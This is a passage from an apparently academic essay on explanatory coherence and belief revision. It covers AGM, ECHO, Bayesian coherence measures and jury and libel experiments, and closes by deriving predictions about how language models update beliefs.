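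The best-known logical theory of belief change is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, set out its rules. A person's beliefs form a set K that includes everything that follows from them. Expansion, written K + α, adds a proposition α and its consequences without checking for conflicts. Contraction, K − α, removes α along with enough other beliefs that α no longer follows. Revision, K * α, adds α while keeping the set consistent, and combines the other two operations:

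K * α = (K − ¬α) + α

In the AGM theory of belief revision, we accept a new belief α by first giving up whatever implies that α is false, then adding α. Suppose we believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú and that they are compatriots. We conclude that Massaguassú is in Portugal, and then learn that it is in Brazil. We must give up at least one of the three original beliefs, but the AGM rules don't determine which. That choice requires a ranking of how firmly we hold each belief, called epistemic entrenchment. In a coherence model, the choice depends on what each belief explains.

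AGM and coherence also give different results in particular cases. Under AGM the new proposition always ends up in the revised set, whereas ECHO can reject an observation that conflicts with a strong theory. And if the new proposition doesn't contradict K, revision is the same as expansion, so no existing belief is removed. For example, someone who has seen only the wet lawn and thought only of rain believes it rained. She then notices the dripping tap and realises that the sprinkler would explain both. Under AGM she still believes it rained, because a dripping tap is compatible with rain. In the coherence model she drops that belief, because the sprinkler now explains two observations and rain only one.

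In consistency-based belief revision, removing a belief (contraction) never adds another. But if we delete rain from the network with two observations, the sprinkler becomes the only explanation of the wet lawn, and it is now accepted in the most coherent division of the propositions. A coherence model therefore predicts that withdrawing one explanation can make people believe another, even without new evidence for it.

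### Probabilistic coherence and Bayesian networks

"Coherence" has a different meaning in probability theory. Credences are probabilistically coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, which require that each credence is between 0 and 1, that a logical truth has credence 1, and that the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their separate credences. The axioms do not require beliefs to support one another, so credences about unrelated things, such as brown chairs, electrons and Thursdays, can be probabilistically coherent.

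Philosophers have also tried to measure mutual support using probabilities. Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the propositions are true by what that probability would be if they were independent. The overlap measure, due to Olsson and Glass, divides the same probability by the probability that at least one proposition is true. Trpin and Justin use the example of two propositions, that a restaurant is crowded and that it is noisy. If each has a probability of 0.5 and both together 0.4, Shogenji's measure gives 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6, and a value above 1 means that the propositions support each other. The overlap measure gives 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Neither formula includes whether one proposition explains another. Two symptoms of the same disease would score highly on both measures, but in ECHO they are connected only through the disease that explains them.

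The closest probabilistic counterpart to ECHO is the Bayesian network, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. Each node is a variable, such as whether it rained, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities given each combination of its direct causes. Trpin and Justin use a standard example in which clouds affect both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make the grass wet. The probability of rain starts at 0.5. Seeing wet grass raises it to 0.71, and then learning that the sprinkler was on lowers it to 0.32. ECHO needs a negative link between rain and the sprinkler to produce a similar effect. In the Bayesian network, the drop follows from the probabilities, partly because the sprinkler is a good explanation of the wet grass and partly because people use it mostly on clear days.

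Thagard examined how to convert an ECHO network into one of Pearl's networks. In ECHO, hypotheses that jointly explain something support one another, but Pearl's networks can't represent this mutual support because their arrows can't form a circle. The conversion would have to merge such hypotheses into a single node covering every combination of them. An effect with n possible causes would also need a probability for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of those causes. Thagard calculated that the Copernicus simulation would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, of which ECHO's links could supply only 469. He concluded that probability theory suits "Eternal Beings" and that people have to rely on explanation.

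This is a good argument that people don't store complete probability tables, but it is less clear that ECHO avoids the problem. By default, ECHO treats every explanation that uses one hypothesis as equally strong, which is a crude guess about thousands of unknown probabilities. Users who know more can set the strengths themselves. In Pearl's example, a burglary or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm, and a user might give burglary a strength of 0.8 as an explanation of the alarm and earthquake 0.1. Thagard accepts that ECHO might give a defective answer when there are few variables and we know all the probabilities, and that we should then calculate the answer directly.

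### Does coherence make truth more likely?

Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it isn't obvious why it should be evidence about the world. Philosophers call this the isolation objection. A related worry is that for any coherent system of beliefs, there may be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. The rain example had this problem when we removed the evidence links and four divisions tied.

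Thagard and Verbeurgt's answer is data priority. Observations are partly caused by the world, so hypotheses that cohere with them have some connection to it. As the *Stanford Encyclopedia* points out, this makes Thagard's theory a form of weak foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have a little support of their own, which coherence can increase. Whether coherence does increase that support has been debated since the 1990s.

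Klein and Warfield argued in 1994 that greater coherence can make a set of beliefs less likely to be true. Their argument runs as follows:

1. We can often make a set of beliefs more coherent by adding a belief that explains some of the others.
2. Unless the new belief is certain given the others, the larger set is less likely to be entirely true.
3. So a more coherent set can be less likely to be entirely true than a less coherent one.

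In the broken window example, suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the boy threw the stone and, if he did, a 0.6 chance that he was angry with the owner. The chance that both are true is only 0.3, yet adding his anger made ECHO more confident that he threw the stone. A common reply is that we also need to consider why someone adds a belief. If a neighbour tells us that the boy was angry, we should compare probabilities after hearing her report, which may well make it more likely that he threw the stone. That reply works if someone witnessed the motive but fails if the believer invented it.

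In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis observed that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make the story highly probable. He thought this required each witness to have at least a little credibility to begin with. BonJour held that agreement could be convincing even if each report was worthless alone. Huemer in 1997 and Olsson in 2002 proved that Lewis was right, given two premises about reports R₁ and R₂, each stating that a proposition A is true.

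- Independence: once we know whether A is true, one report tells us nothing further about the other. So P(R₂ | R₁, A) = P(R₂ | A), and likewise if A is false.
- No individual credibility: neither report changes the probability of A. So P(A | R₁) = P(A | R₂) = P(A).

Each witness is just as likely to report A when it is false as when it is true, by the second premise. The first premise allows us to multiply these probabilities, so the two reports together are also equally likely whether A is true or false. Therefore P(A | R₁, R₂) = P(A), which means the witnesses' agreement is no evidence for A.

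Agreement between witnesses does raise the probability of what they report if each witness has a little credibility. Suppose A has a probability of 0.1, and each witness is three times as likely to report A if it is true than if it is false. One report raises the probability to 0.25, two raise it to 0.5, and three to 0.75. Coherence can therefore only amplify support that already exists. This is a problem for BonJour but not for Thagard, who gives observations some acceptability from the start.

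Bovens and Hartmann's 2003 theorem is more troubling because it applies even when the witnesses are credible. They assume that the coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of the propositions in it. They compare sets that are equally likely to be entirely true before independent, equally reliable witnesses report them. If coherence is a guide to truth, the more coherent set should be more probable after the reports, however reliable the witnesses are. Bovens and Hartmann prove that no measure of coherence satisfies this condition.

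An invented case with three propositions shows why. Let x be the chance that a witness reports a proposition if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true, and let aᵢ be the initial probability that exactly i of the three are false. After three reports, the probability that all are true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

In the first set, a₀ to a₃ are 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.6. In the second, they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. With good witnesses (x = 0.1), the first set is less probable than the second (0.77 versus 0.85). With poor witnesses (x = 0.5), the first set is more probable (0.31 versus 0.29). Whichever set we call more coherent will therefore be less probable with some witnesses.

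A defender of explanatory coherence has to do more than reject the assumption that coherence depends only on probabilities, because any ranking that ignores the witnesses' reliability faces the same reversal. ECHO could account for reliability through the strength of its evidence links, but someone would have to set those strengths, and the default gives every observation the same one.

In *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, Poston (2021) defends BonJour by applying Thagard's principles to the witnesses. He calculated the scores by hand, giving every constraint a weight of 1. With a single report, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" explain it equally well and score the same. With two matching reports, he adds as evidence that the reports agree and that nobody has seen the witnesses in contact. Either the witnesses are truthful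 and independent, or they are misleading and colluding. The truthful explanation scores higher, at 12, so agreement seems to confirm what neither report could confirm alone.

The margin is small, however. The collusion story scores 11, and the whole difference comes from one link, between the witnesses' independence and the lack of observed contact. If colluding witnesses would hide their meetings, collusion explains the lack of contact too, and the two stories score the same. Poston also has to forbid accepting contradictory hypotheses, because accepting everything would score 17. ECHO's default weights would remove that problem.

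Poston's model does not refute the theorem either. He thinks that learning that witnesses agree gives us a reason to trust each of them, and that the premise of no individual credibility then stops being true. But if neither report was evidence alone and the two together are, the independence premise must be false. Huemer himself has since proposed weaker versions of both premises that allow agreement to count as evidence. The remaining dispute is over which premises describe real witnesses, and Poston's example gives reasonable support to the view that we often judge witnesses' honesty and their story together.

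Coherence might be a useful rule of thumb even if it doesn't guarantee truth. In 2011 physicists doubted a measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light because it clashed with relativity, and the error was traced to a faulty cable. But physicists also took decades to correct Millikan's slightly wrong value for the charge of the electron, partly because they distrusted results that differed from his. Trpin and Justin simulated this trade-off with agents learning the probabilities in the sprinkler network. Ordinary agents used all the evidence they received, while others rejected any batch that would make their picture of the most probable situation less coherent, according to measures such as Shogenji's.

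After 50 rounds, rejecting evidence helped most when 30% of the observed values were random errors and the agents had started with nearly correct beliefs. It was slightly harmful when only 5% were errors and the agents had started with poor beliefs. When some of the evidence came from a consistently biased source, the filter almost always made agents less accurate, and in some runs they moved away from the truth while agents without the filter approached it. The filter protects beliefs that are already good, but an agent cannot use it to tell whether its own beliefs are good.

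## Experiments on how people weigh many linked propositions

Psychologists can test ECHO by comparing its activations with people's ratings. Experiments that change one proposition and measure the effects on the rest give stronger evidence, because they test an unusual prediction. If ECHO describes how people think, a new reason for a conclusion should also change how they rate old evidence unrelated to that reason.

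### Ratings compared with ECHO's activations

In *Modeling an Experimental Study of Explanatory Coherence* (1991), Schank and Ranney gave 48 people short texts about invented disputes in physics, medicine, linguistics and wine naming, each built to match an ECHO network. In the physics text, Sue and Amy disagree about a particle. Sue believes it is a "zipton", which would explain its charge and high energy, and adds that physicists think ziptons are common. Amy believes it is a "blinkon", which would explain its high energy and baryon number. Readers rated each statement from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable).

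ECHO favours Sue's hypothesis in this version, but switches to Amy's once the text adds the particle's positive spin, which only a blinkon would explain. Readers' ratings, averaged over the four subjects, moved the same way. The rating for Amy's hypothesis rose from 3.48 to 4.12 and the rating for Sue's fell from 3.58 to 3.27, though only the rise was statistically significant. Readers had rated the two hypotheses almost equally at first, so they did not have to abandon an earlier preference to favour Amy's.

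Another version gave Amy a background reason of her own, that physicists think blinkons are easy to detect. In ECHO, this raises the activation of her hypothesis again, just as the boy's anger did for the hypothesis that he threw the stone. The readers' ratings rose only from 4.12 to 4.29, so this sort of reason seems to affect people's judgments less than ECHO predicts.

The order of the text made no significant difference. Amy's hypothesis led by 0.69 points when her theory came first and by 0.39 when Sue's did.

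Overall, ECHO's ranking of the propositions correlated at 0.67 with individual readers' rankings when Schank and Ranney used settings from earlier work. In one notable mismatch, ECHO gave the background reasons lower activations than the hypotheses they explained, but readers rated the reasons higher. In interviews, some readers explained that people politely say "think" when they know. Schank and Ranney therefore linked the background reasons to the evidence unit, at half the strength of an observation. With this change and slightly higher decay and data excitation, the correlation rose to 0.78. They made these adjustments after seeing the ratings, so 0.67 is the fairer measure of how well ECHO predicted them.

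Even the correlation of 0.78 is easier to reach than it looks, because readers rated observations at about 6.5 and hypotheses between 3 and 5. A rule that only separates observations from hypotheses, ignoring every link between them, would correlate at 0.95 with the seven average ratings for the second version of the text. Averages are less noisy than individual ratings, so the two correlations aren't directly comparable. The readers' new preference for Amy's hypothesis is better evidence for ECHO than the 0.78 correlation is.

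Readers also tended to treat the rival hypotheses as compatible, especially in the medical text, even though every text stated that they conflicted. An experimenter therefore can't assume that people see a conflict wherever the network has a negative link.

### Breadth, simplicity and a rival network

In 1993, Read and Marcus-Newhall tested Thagard's principles on everyday explanations. In one story, Cheryl has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. She might have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus, or she might be pregnant. People preferred pregnancy, which explains all three symptoms by itself. Across several studies, they favoured explanations that covered more of the evidence, needed fewer assumptions and could themselves be explained. They also rated an explanation lower when a good alternative was available. ECHO reproduced the ratings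 closely.

Pregnancy is also more probable than three separate misfortunes, so Cheryl's case doesn't show that people value simplicity for its own sake. In 2007, Tania Lombrozo separated simplicity from probability by telling participants how common some invented alien diseases were. Many still chose one disease over two when the figures made the pair more probable, and it took a large difference in probability to change their minds. People therefore seem to place some value on simplicity itself.

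Van Overwalle, in *Causal Explanation as Constraint Satisfaction*, accepted the findings but not ECHO as their explanation. ECHO doesn't learn, so someone has to assign the strengths of explanations. It also ignores how often a cause and its effect occur together, which matters a great deal when we judge causes. He proposed a feedforward network, in which activation passes only from causes to effects. It learns from examples by the delta rule:

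change in weight = learning rate × (actual effect − predicted effect)

This network reproduced all four of Read and Marcus-Newhall's effects, often more closely than ECHO, though not perfectly. It still depends on the modeller's judgment, because someone has to choose the examples it learns from. But the result shows that people can follow Thagard's principles even if their minds don't work like ECHO. To tell which network better describes people, we need to know whether reaching a conclusion changes how they see the evidence. A feedforward network can't produce that change because it sends nothing back from the conclusion to the evidence.

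### The libel case

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, looked for this backward influence by having students act as judges. In their case, an investor named Jack Smith posts a negative message about the software company Quest on the internet. Quest's share price collapses, the company goes bankrupt, and it sues Smith for libel. The two sides dispute six points:

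- whether the message was true
- whether it caused the collapse or bad management did
- whether Smith acted out of spite
- whether he broke a company regulation
- whether the law should regulate speech on the internet
- whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't

Before reading the Quest case, students judged the same points in separate vignettes about other people and companies. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the points again. Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Ratings ran from −5 to 5, with positive numbers favouring Quest. The average rating rose from 0.37 to 1.42 among students who decided for Quest and fell from −0.20 to −1.56 among those who decided for Smith.

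The correlations between the students' positions changed even more:

| Pair | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and cause | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| Cause and motive | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Cause and analogy | −0.30 | 0.53 |
| Motive and analogy | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Analogy and verdict | −0.03 | 0.68 |

Only two of the 21 correlations were significantly positive before the case, and 20 were afterwards. Smith's motive has no bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper, so the two points are connected only because each favours one verdict. If students had added up the arguments, their verdicts would have correlated with their ratings, but the ratings would not have begun to correlate with one another. Most likely, the verdict a student was moving towards altered the ratings of all the arguments. At first, students who liked the newspaper analogy also tended slightly to like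 the telephone analogy (a correlation of 0.28), but by the end the correlation was −0.65.

Holyoak and Simon also tested whether the students were only justifying a decision they had already made. They told 30 students to delay their verdict until another judge had ruled on a related case. While waiting, the students stated which way they leaned and then rated the arguments. Their ratings had already shifted about as far as they would after the verdict. Six of the 30 later decided against their first leaning, which suggests that it wasn't a settled decision, although the main analysis left those six out. The experiment shows that the shift comes before a firm verdict, but it doesn't show that the shift comes before any preference, because the students stated a leaning before they rated the arguments.

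### Changing one fact about Smith

In a third experiment, Holyoak and Simon changed Smith's history. Half of the 64 students read that he had a record of constructive criticism of companies, and half that he had a record of harming and libelling them. Of those who read the bad record, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read the good one. The record also changed opinions on points other than Smith's motive. The two groups started at about the same place (−0.27 and 0.01) but ended at 0.93 with the bad record and −0.71 with the good one.

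Simon et al. (2004) later slightly overstated this result, describing a shift in all the other inferences, including ones unrelated to the change. Tested individually, the differences were significant for truth, cause and the company regulation, but not for the analogy (p = 0.12) or the regulation of speech (p = 0.28), which have least to do with Smith's character.

A simpler explanation is that Smith's history of libel made him less credible, so students distrusted each of his claims directly. Holyoak and Simon compared the two accounts statistically. In the coherence account, Smith's history affects the judgment of his motive, which affects the verdict, which affects everything else. This account fitted the data better than three versions of the credibility account, but it fitted well only after they added a link between truth and cause that the data had suggested. Each arrow in the model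 points only one way, so the comparison didn't test whether influence runs in both directions.

The effects also appeared in a second case, about employees' bonuses at an internet company. Students who had read about the bad Smith were more inclined to attribute the company's profits to whichever cause helped the side that used the newspaper analogy. The effect was small, and the difference in verdicts was not significant. Students also misremembered their own earlier opinions. Smith's supporters had started at −0.34, but about half an hour later they recalled starting at −0.81. People may therefore not realise how far their opinions have shifted.

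Holyoak and Simon reproduced the pattern with a relative of ECHO called Co3. They gave a simulated student weak, mixed opinions and linked each argument to the verdict it supported. A slight initial dislike of internet regulation was enough to make the network accept every argument for Smith and give the verdict for Smith an activation of 0.92. This shows how someone can become certain about a nearly balanced case. However, Co3 does not account for simplicity, and its links need not be explanations, so the libel experiments support constraint satisfaction in general more than Thagard's particular principles.

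### Confidence

Students in the first libel experiment split almost evenly over the verdict, but three quarters of them rated their confidence at one of the top two of five levels. Constraint satisfaction predicts this high confidence, because the network weakens the losing side's arguments as it strengthens the winner's. Confidence corresponds to the gap in activation between the two verdicts.

The psychologist Andreas Glöckner has turned this idea into more exact predictions. In 2011, he and Arndt Bröder had people use several cues to judge which of two cities was larger, and compared models on choices, response times and confidence together. A constraint satisfaction network best fit 77.5% of participants, and a rule that relies on the most valid cue that distinguishes the cities best fit 15%. Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch reported in 2012 that extra information could speed up a decision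 if it agreed with the rest, whereas a model that works through cues one by one would predict a slower decision. These tasks use cues rather than explanations, but they test predictions made before the modeller knows the answer.

### The cheating case

In *The Coherence Effect* (2015), Simon, Stenstrom and Read asked whether feelings take part in the same process. Participants had to decide whether a student, Debbie Miller, had cheated on an exam. A proctor saw her crouching over her papers and later found course notes in her pocket. Debbie blamed an old back injury for the crouching, and her professor vouched for her. Some participants also read that a suspected drunk driver had killed Debbie's younger brother four months earlier.

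The death of Debbie's brother is not evidence about whether she cheated on the exam. Yet only 29.8% of participants who read about his death decided that she had cheated, compared with 48.1% of those who did not read about it. The participants who read about it also agreed more with interpretations of the evidence that favoured her, such as that the proctor was on her first day and keen to catch someone. Their average agreement was 0.84, compared with 0.06 for the other participants, on a scale from −5 to 5.

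These figures leave out 47 people who had read about the death. Most of them thought that a tragedy makes a student more likely to cheat, and 61.7% of them found Debbie guilty. Simon and colleagues did not ask the control group whether a tragedy has this effect, so the exclusion removed suspicious participants from only one group. Including them raises the proportion of that group who found her guilty from 29.8% to about 36%. The difference from the control group is then smaller but remains, and Simon and colleagues report that only one of their results loses significance.

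They then built a network in which the brother's death connects only to sympathy, and compared it with one that lacked the death. For eight measures, including likelihood of guilt, anger and agreement with the evidence, they correlated the difference between the two networks with the difference between the two groups of people. The correlation was 0.68. This measures how well the network predicted which judgments would move most, not how closely its activations matched people's ratings. With only eight points, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.05 to 0.94. In a companion study, some participants read that cheating had been harming the university, which made them want it to win, and the same comparison gave a correlation of 0.86.

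In the sympathy network, "cheated" settled at 0.45 and "did not cheat" at 0.72, so both counted as accepted. Simon and colleagues were modelling one person, who would have to choose between them, though the result might represent a divided group. They offer the simulations as a demonstration that constraint satisfaction can produce such shifts. The simulations do show that, but they don't rule out other mechanisms.

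### Jurors' stories and the order of evidence

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed a similar account of jurors, called the story model. In this model, a juror first arranges the evidence into a story with causes and motives, then learns what each possible verdict requires, and chooses the verdict that best fits the story. A story is more acceptable if it is coherent, complete and the only good one available.

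Byrne (1995), in *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model*, entered two jurors' stories into ECHO. Both jurors had watched the same testimony about Frank Johnson, who admitted stabbing Alan Caldwell to death. Juror 109 thought that Johnson had gone to the bar hoping to avoid trouble and had drawn his knife to protect himself. Juror 128's story led to a verdict of first-degree murder. ECHO reached the same verdict as each juror, with an activation of 0.40 for "not guilty" in Juror 109's network and 0.57 for first-degree murder in Juror 128's. Second-degree murder was fairly close in Juror 128's network, at 0.49.

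The testimony contradicted itself, yet adding it made both stories more coherent. ECHO accepted all of Johnson's testimony in Juror 109's network and rejected almost all of it in Juror 128's. A juror's existing story can therefore affect whether a witness seems honest.

Using the jurors' own explanations partly answers the objection that ECHO's programmers choose its explanations, but Byrne still chose 19 pieces of testimony and decided how they connected to each story. Two jurors are also too few to show how often ECHO would get a verdict wrong. Because each juror described a story that already pointed to a verdict, the simulation can't show that the story produced the verdict.

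Pennington and Hastie published an experiment in 1988 that gave better evidence that a side does better when its story is easy to construct. They kept the evidence the same and changed its order. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of the story and the defence's was presented witness by witness, 78% of participants voted guilty. When they swapped the two arrangements, 31% did.

The result fits the story model but is hard for ECHO to explain, because ECHO normally takes in all the propositions at once and doesn't represent their order. Order also matters in diagnosis. Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* describes a study by Scholz and colleagues in which people heard a series of symptoms and had to work out which chemical had caused them. Each chemical had its own part of the screen. When a symptom pointed to two chemicals, people looked longer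 at the part for the chemical that earlier symptoms had favoured. This may be why early evidence often counts for more. A network could behave this way if it began settling before it had all the evidence, as Co3 can. Schank and Ranney found no reliable effect of order with their texts, but their readers had the whole argument on paper and no time limit.

### How much of the shift is bias?

Simon and Read think coherence shifts underlie many well-known biases, including confirmation bias and the halo effect, in which one good trait makes a person's unrelated traits look better. They judge reasoning by three norms. A conclusion should rest only on relevant considerations, a judgment of one thing should not change because of something unrelated, and reasoning should run from evidence to conclusion, not the reverse. They think the process is mostly useful but goes wrong when the network contains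 links or elements that should not affect the judgment.

A Bayesian reasoner can also appear to reason backwards. In another of the 2015 experiments, participants judged whether Jason Wells was guilty of stealing from his employer's safe and killing a guard. A witness who was "absolutely certain" that he had seen Jason raised the average estimate of his guilt from 53% to 67%, compared with a witness who was not certain at all. Jason had also repaid a large debt three days after the crime. If the money he used had a 0.9 chance of being stolen given his guilt and no chance given his innocence, the probability that it was stolen should rise from 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.48 to 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.60, even though the witness knew nothing about the debt. This revision is correct because the testimony and the source of the money are both linked to Jason's guilt.

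Two Bayesian reasoners can come to disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp showed this in 2014 using Bayesian networks, and people in their experiment tended to change their beliefs in the directions the networks predicted. For example, two readers might see a critic praise some poems. One is 90% confident that the critic has good taste, and the other is 90% confident that he has terrible taste. A critic with good taste praises 60% of good poems and 20% of bad ones, while a critic with terrible taste praises 20% of good poems and 60% of bad ones. If the first reader starts with a credence of 0.6 that the poems are good and the second starts with 0.4, their credences after the praise are 0.78 and 0.22. Both readers have followed Bayes' rule, so polarisation alone does not show bias.

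This account could explain part of the libel results, since someone who decides that Smith is malicious has some reason to doubt his message too. It less easily explains the responses to one of the statements about Jason, that he could hardly have reached a swim meet in time if he had committed the crime. The statement assumes he is guilty, so a more confident witness should not affect how much people agree with it. Yet average agreement with this statement and one other that favoured Jason fell from 1.05 to 0.19. The account also doesn't easily explain the effect of Debbie's bereavement or the students' false memories of their own opinions.

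These experiments suggest that people shift their ratings of evidence towards their conclusions, and that some of this shift is justified. It is hard to say how much, because neither Holyoak and Simon nor Simon and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to the same ratings. Simon and Read also allow a positive link between any two elements that favour the same conclusion, even if nothing else connects them, so a modeller can fit almost any shift after seeing the results. In a stricter test, researchers would fix the links in advance and predict which ratings should change and which should not.

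### Explaining a contradiction instead of removing it

In most of these experiments, people choose between explanations that the experimenter has supplied. Sangeet Khemlani and Philip Johnson-Laird instead studied how people deal with a contradiction on their own. Suppose we believe that if someone pulls the trigger, the pistol fires, and then learn that someone pulled the trigger and the pistol did not fire. A principle of minimal change would recommend the smallest repair, which is to give up the general rule and change nothing else.

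In *The need to explain* (2011), Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found that people tend to invent an explanation instead, such as that someone had unloaded the pistol. Participants in three experiments judged explanations more probable than minimal repairs. This can't be right when the explanation implies the repair. If someone unloaded the pistol, the rule failed, so the explanation can't be more probable than the claim that the rule failed.

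These findings count against minimal change as a description of people, and they support Thagard's emphasis on explanation. ECHO even reproduces people's error about probability, as it did with the broken window. But the participants began by thinking of the unloaded pistol, and ECHO can't invent hypotheses. In real disputes, a new hypothesis may decide the outcome.

In 2012, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird reported five studies in which people who had invented an explanation for an inconsistency between two statements were worse at detecting it afterwards. They had come to read one of the statements, a general rule, as allowing exceptions, so it no longer seemed to conflict with the other.

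## What coherence models predict about language models, and how to test it

Developers don't build language models to seek coherence. The reason to expect it anyway is that the models learn from what people write:

1. People's judgments tend towards coherence, and their writing records those judgments.
2. Training to predict text rewards a model for reproducing the patterns in that text.
3. So when a language model receives new information, its answers should change in the way that coherence models say people's beliefs change.

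### What training passes on

The students in Holyoak and Simon's research shifted their ratings to fit their verdicts. Most people write after reaching a conclusion, so a court opinion or a film review is probably more coherent than the thinking behind it. But writing seldom records a change of mind, because authors who change their minds usually rewrite the earlier draft. A language model could therefore learn what coherent positions look like without learning how people move from one to another.

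Different authors also contradict each other. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) tested what a model learns when each author is consistent but the authors disagree. They invented a language whose sentences only put objects in order, such as "a comes before b". Fifteen simulated authors, each with a consistent ranking, wrote 100,000 texts. Betz and Richardson made 60 such collections and trained a small model on each.

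The models were inconsistent even though every text was consistent. A model that accepts that a comes before b and b before c should also accept that a comes before c, but some models violated more than 15% of these constraints. Betz and Richardson think that pre-training works like a vote on each sentence. Suppose one author ranks three objects a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. A model that follows the majority on each sentence will accept all three sentences, which can't all be true. Credences of two-thirds in each sentence would accurately reflect this split without violating the laws of probability. But the models also violated the rule for multiplying probabilities, so their credences did not simply reflect disagreement among the texts.

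The models became more consistent when they trained on their own writing. Over 300 steps, each model wrote texts starting from its firmest beliefs, then trained on the sentences it had scored highly, mixed with some of the original ones. Betz and Richardson then introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors believed. Models that used the new sentence in some of their own texts, and kept training on those texts, came to accept it and adjusted related beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Models that trained on the new sentence alone also accepted it, but their other beliefs became badly incoherent. The language contains no explanations, so the experiment concerns logic and probability. It still suggests that consistent writing isn't enough to make a model consistent, and that a model has to work out the consequences of a new fact before its other beliefs will change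 to fit.

It is also unclear how strongly training on prediction favors coherence. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then divided the probability a model gave the correct solution by the total it gave that solution and all the possible errors. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, and smaller models did not favor the correct solution. When the errors all followed one false rule, no model favored the correct solution.

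Training therefore removed some unsystematic errors but usually left a systematic falsehood in place. We would expect this from a learner that favored coherence and could not check the truth independently, but it is weak evidence that models are such learners. Krestnikov suspected that models favor whichever set of answers is easier to compress, but both of his experiments designed to show this failed. Models did favor the truth over one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, by 55.6% to 44.4%.

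Even if both premises were true, they would cover only some kinds of updating. Pre-training rewards a model for continuing a text as its author would, including a text in which someone learns something new, but not for responding well when a developer alters its weights. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect coherence after a model reads a document or a correction than after a knowledge edit.

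### Repeated settling, a single pass and written reasoning

ECHO and a language model also compute their answers differently. In ECHO, linked propositions influence each other, and even the small rain and sprinkler network takes dozens of rounds to settle. In a typical chat model, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, and information passes through the layers once for each new token. If a prompt gives the evidence and then the conclusion, the conclusion cannot change how the model processes the evidence. It can still affect the model's answer to a later question about the evidence, because that answer can draw on both.

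Tokens draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which has a surprising connection to networks that settle. A Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, stores patterns and moves from a partial or noisy pattern towards the stored one it most resembles. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, devised a version with the update

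ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀξ).

Here ξ is the network's current state and the columns of X are the stored patterns. Xᵀξ measures how similar the state is to each pattern. The softmax function turns these similarities into positive weights that add to 1, and a larger β gives more weight to the most similar pattern. The new state is the weighted average of the patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the network's energy, a measure of how far it is from rest, reaches a stable value as the update is repeated. They also showed that attention performs one update, with β set by the size of the network.

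One update is enough when the stored patterns are easy to tell apart, but it takes several when they are harder to distinguish. Suppose the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the state starts at (0.6, 0.4). With β = 20, a single update raises the first number from 0.6 to 0.98. With β = 4, the first update raises it only to 0.69, and reaching 0.98 takes five updates. With β = 1, the state drifts to (0.5, 0.5), an even blend of the two patterns.

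Each layer of a language model has its own weights, so passing through the layers isn't the same as repeating one update. A Hopfield network's links also measure similarity, which is different from explanation, since rain explains a wet lawn but doesn't resemble it. The softmax weights are never negative, so this update has no direct counterpart to ECHO's inhibitory links. Ramsauer and colleagues' result shows that attention can do some settling, but not that it settles on coherent beliefs.

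Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tried to tell which propositions were relevant to or consistent with each other from language models' internal numbers and some simple measures of attention. The error rate was consistently high, though they regarded the experiment as preliminary.

A model that writes out its reasoning can do something closer to ECHO's rounds. It can write down a provisional verdict and draw on it in everything it writes afterwards, including a second look at the evidence. Theoretical results also suggest that writing matters. Huntsman and Thomas explain that a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) probably can't solve large enough 2-SAT problems in a single pass. 2-SAT is the task of deciding whether a set of constraints, each involving at most two propositions,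 can all be satisfied at once. Finding the most coherent set of beliefs is harder still. With enough written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently. *Modern Hopfield Networks Require Chain-of-Thought to Solve NC¹-Hard Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about networks built from Hopfield layers.

These limits apply to problems that can grow without bound, so a single pass might still handle a dispute with ten propositions. But if language models settle towards coherence, the effect should be larger when they reason in writing, especially the effect of a conclusion on how they judge the evidence.

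### Six predictions

Each prediction compares versions of a case that differ in one respect. The ECHO figures are for small networks with Thagard's default settings.

1. Fit. A model accepts a claim more readily if the claim fits and explains what the model already accepts. In ECHO, a hypothesis settles at 0 if it explains nothing, 0.29 if it explains one observation and 0.46 if it explains two. People also preferred explanations that covered more of the evidence. The prediction fails if a model accepts two claims equally when they are equally plausible on their own but one explains much more.

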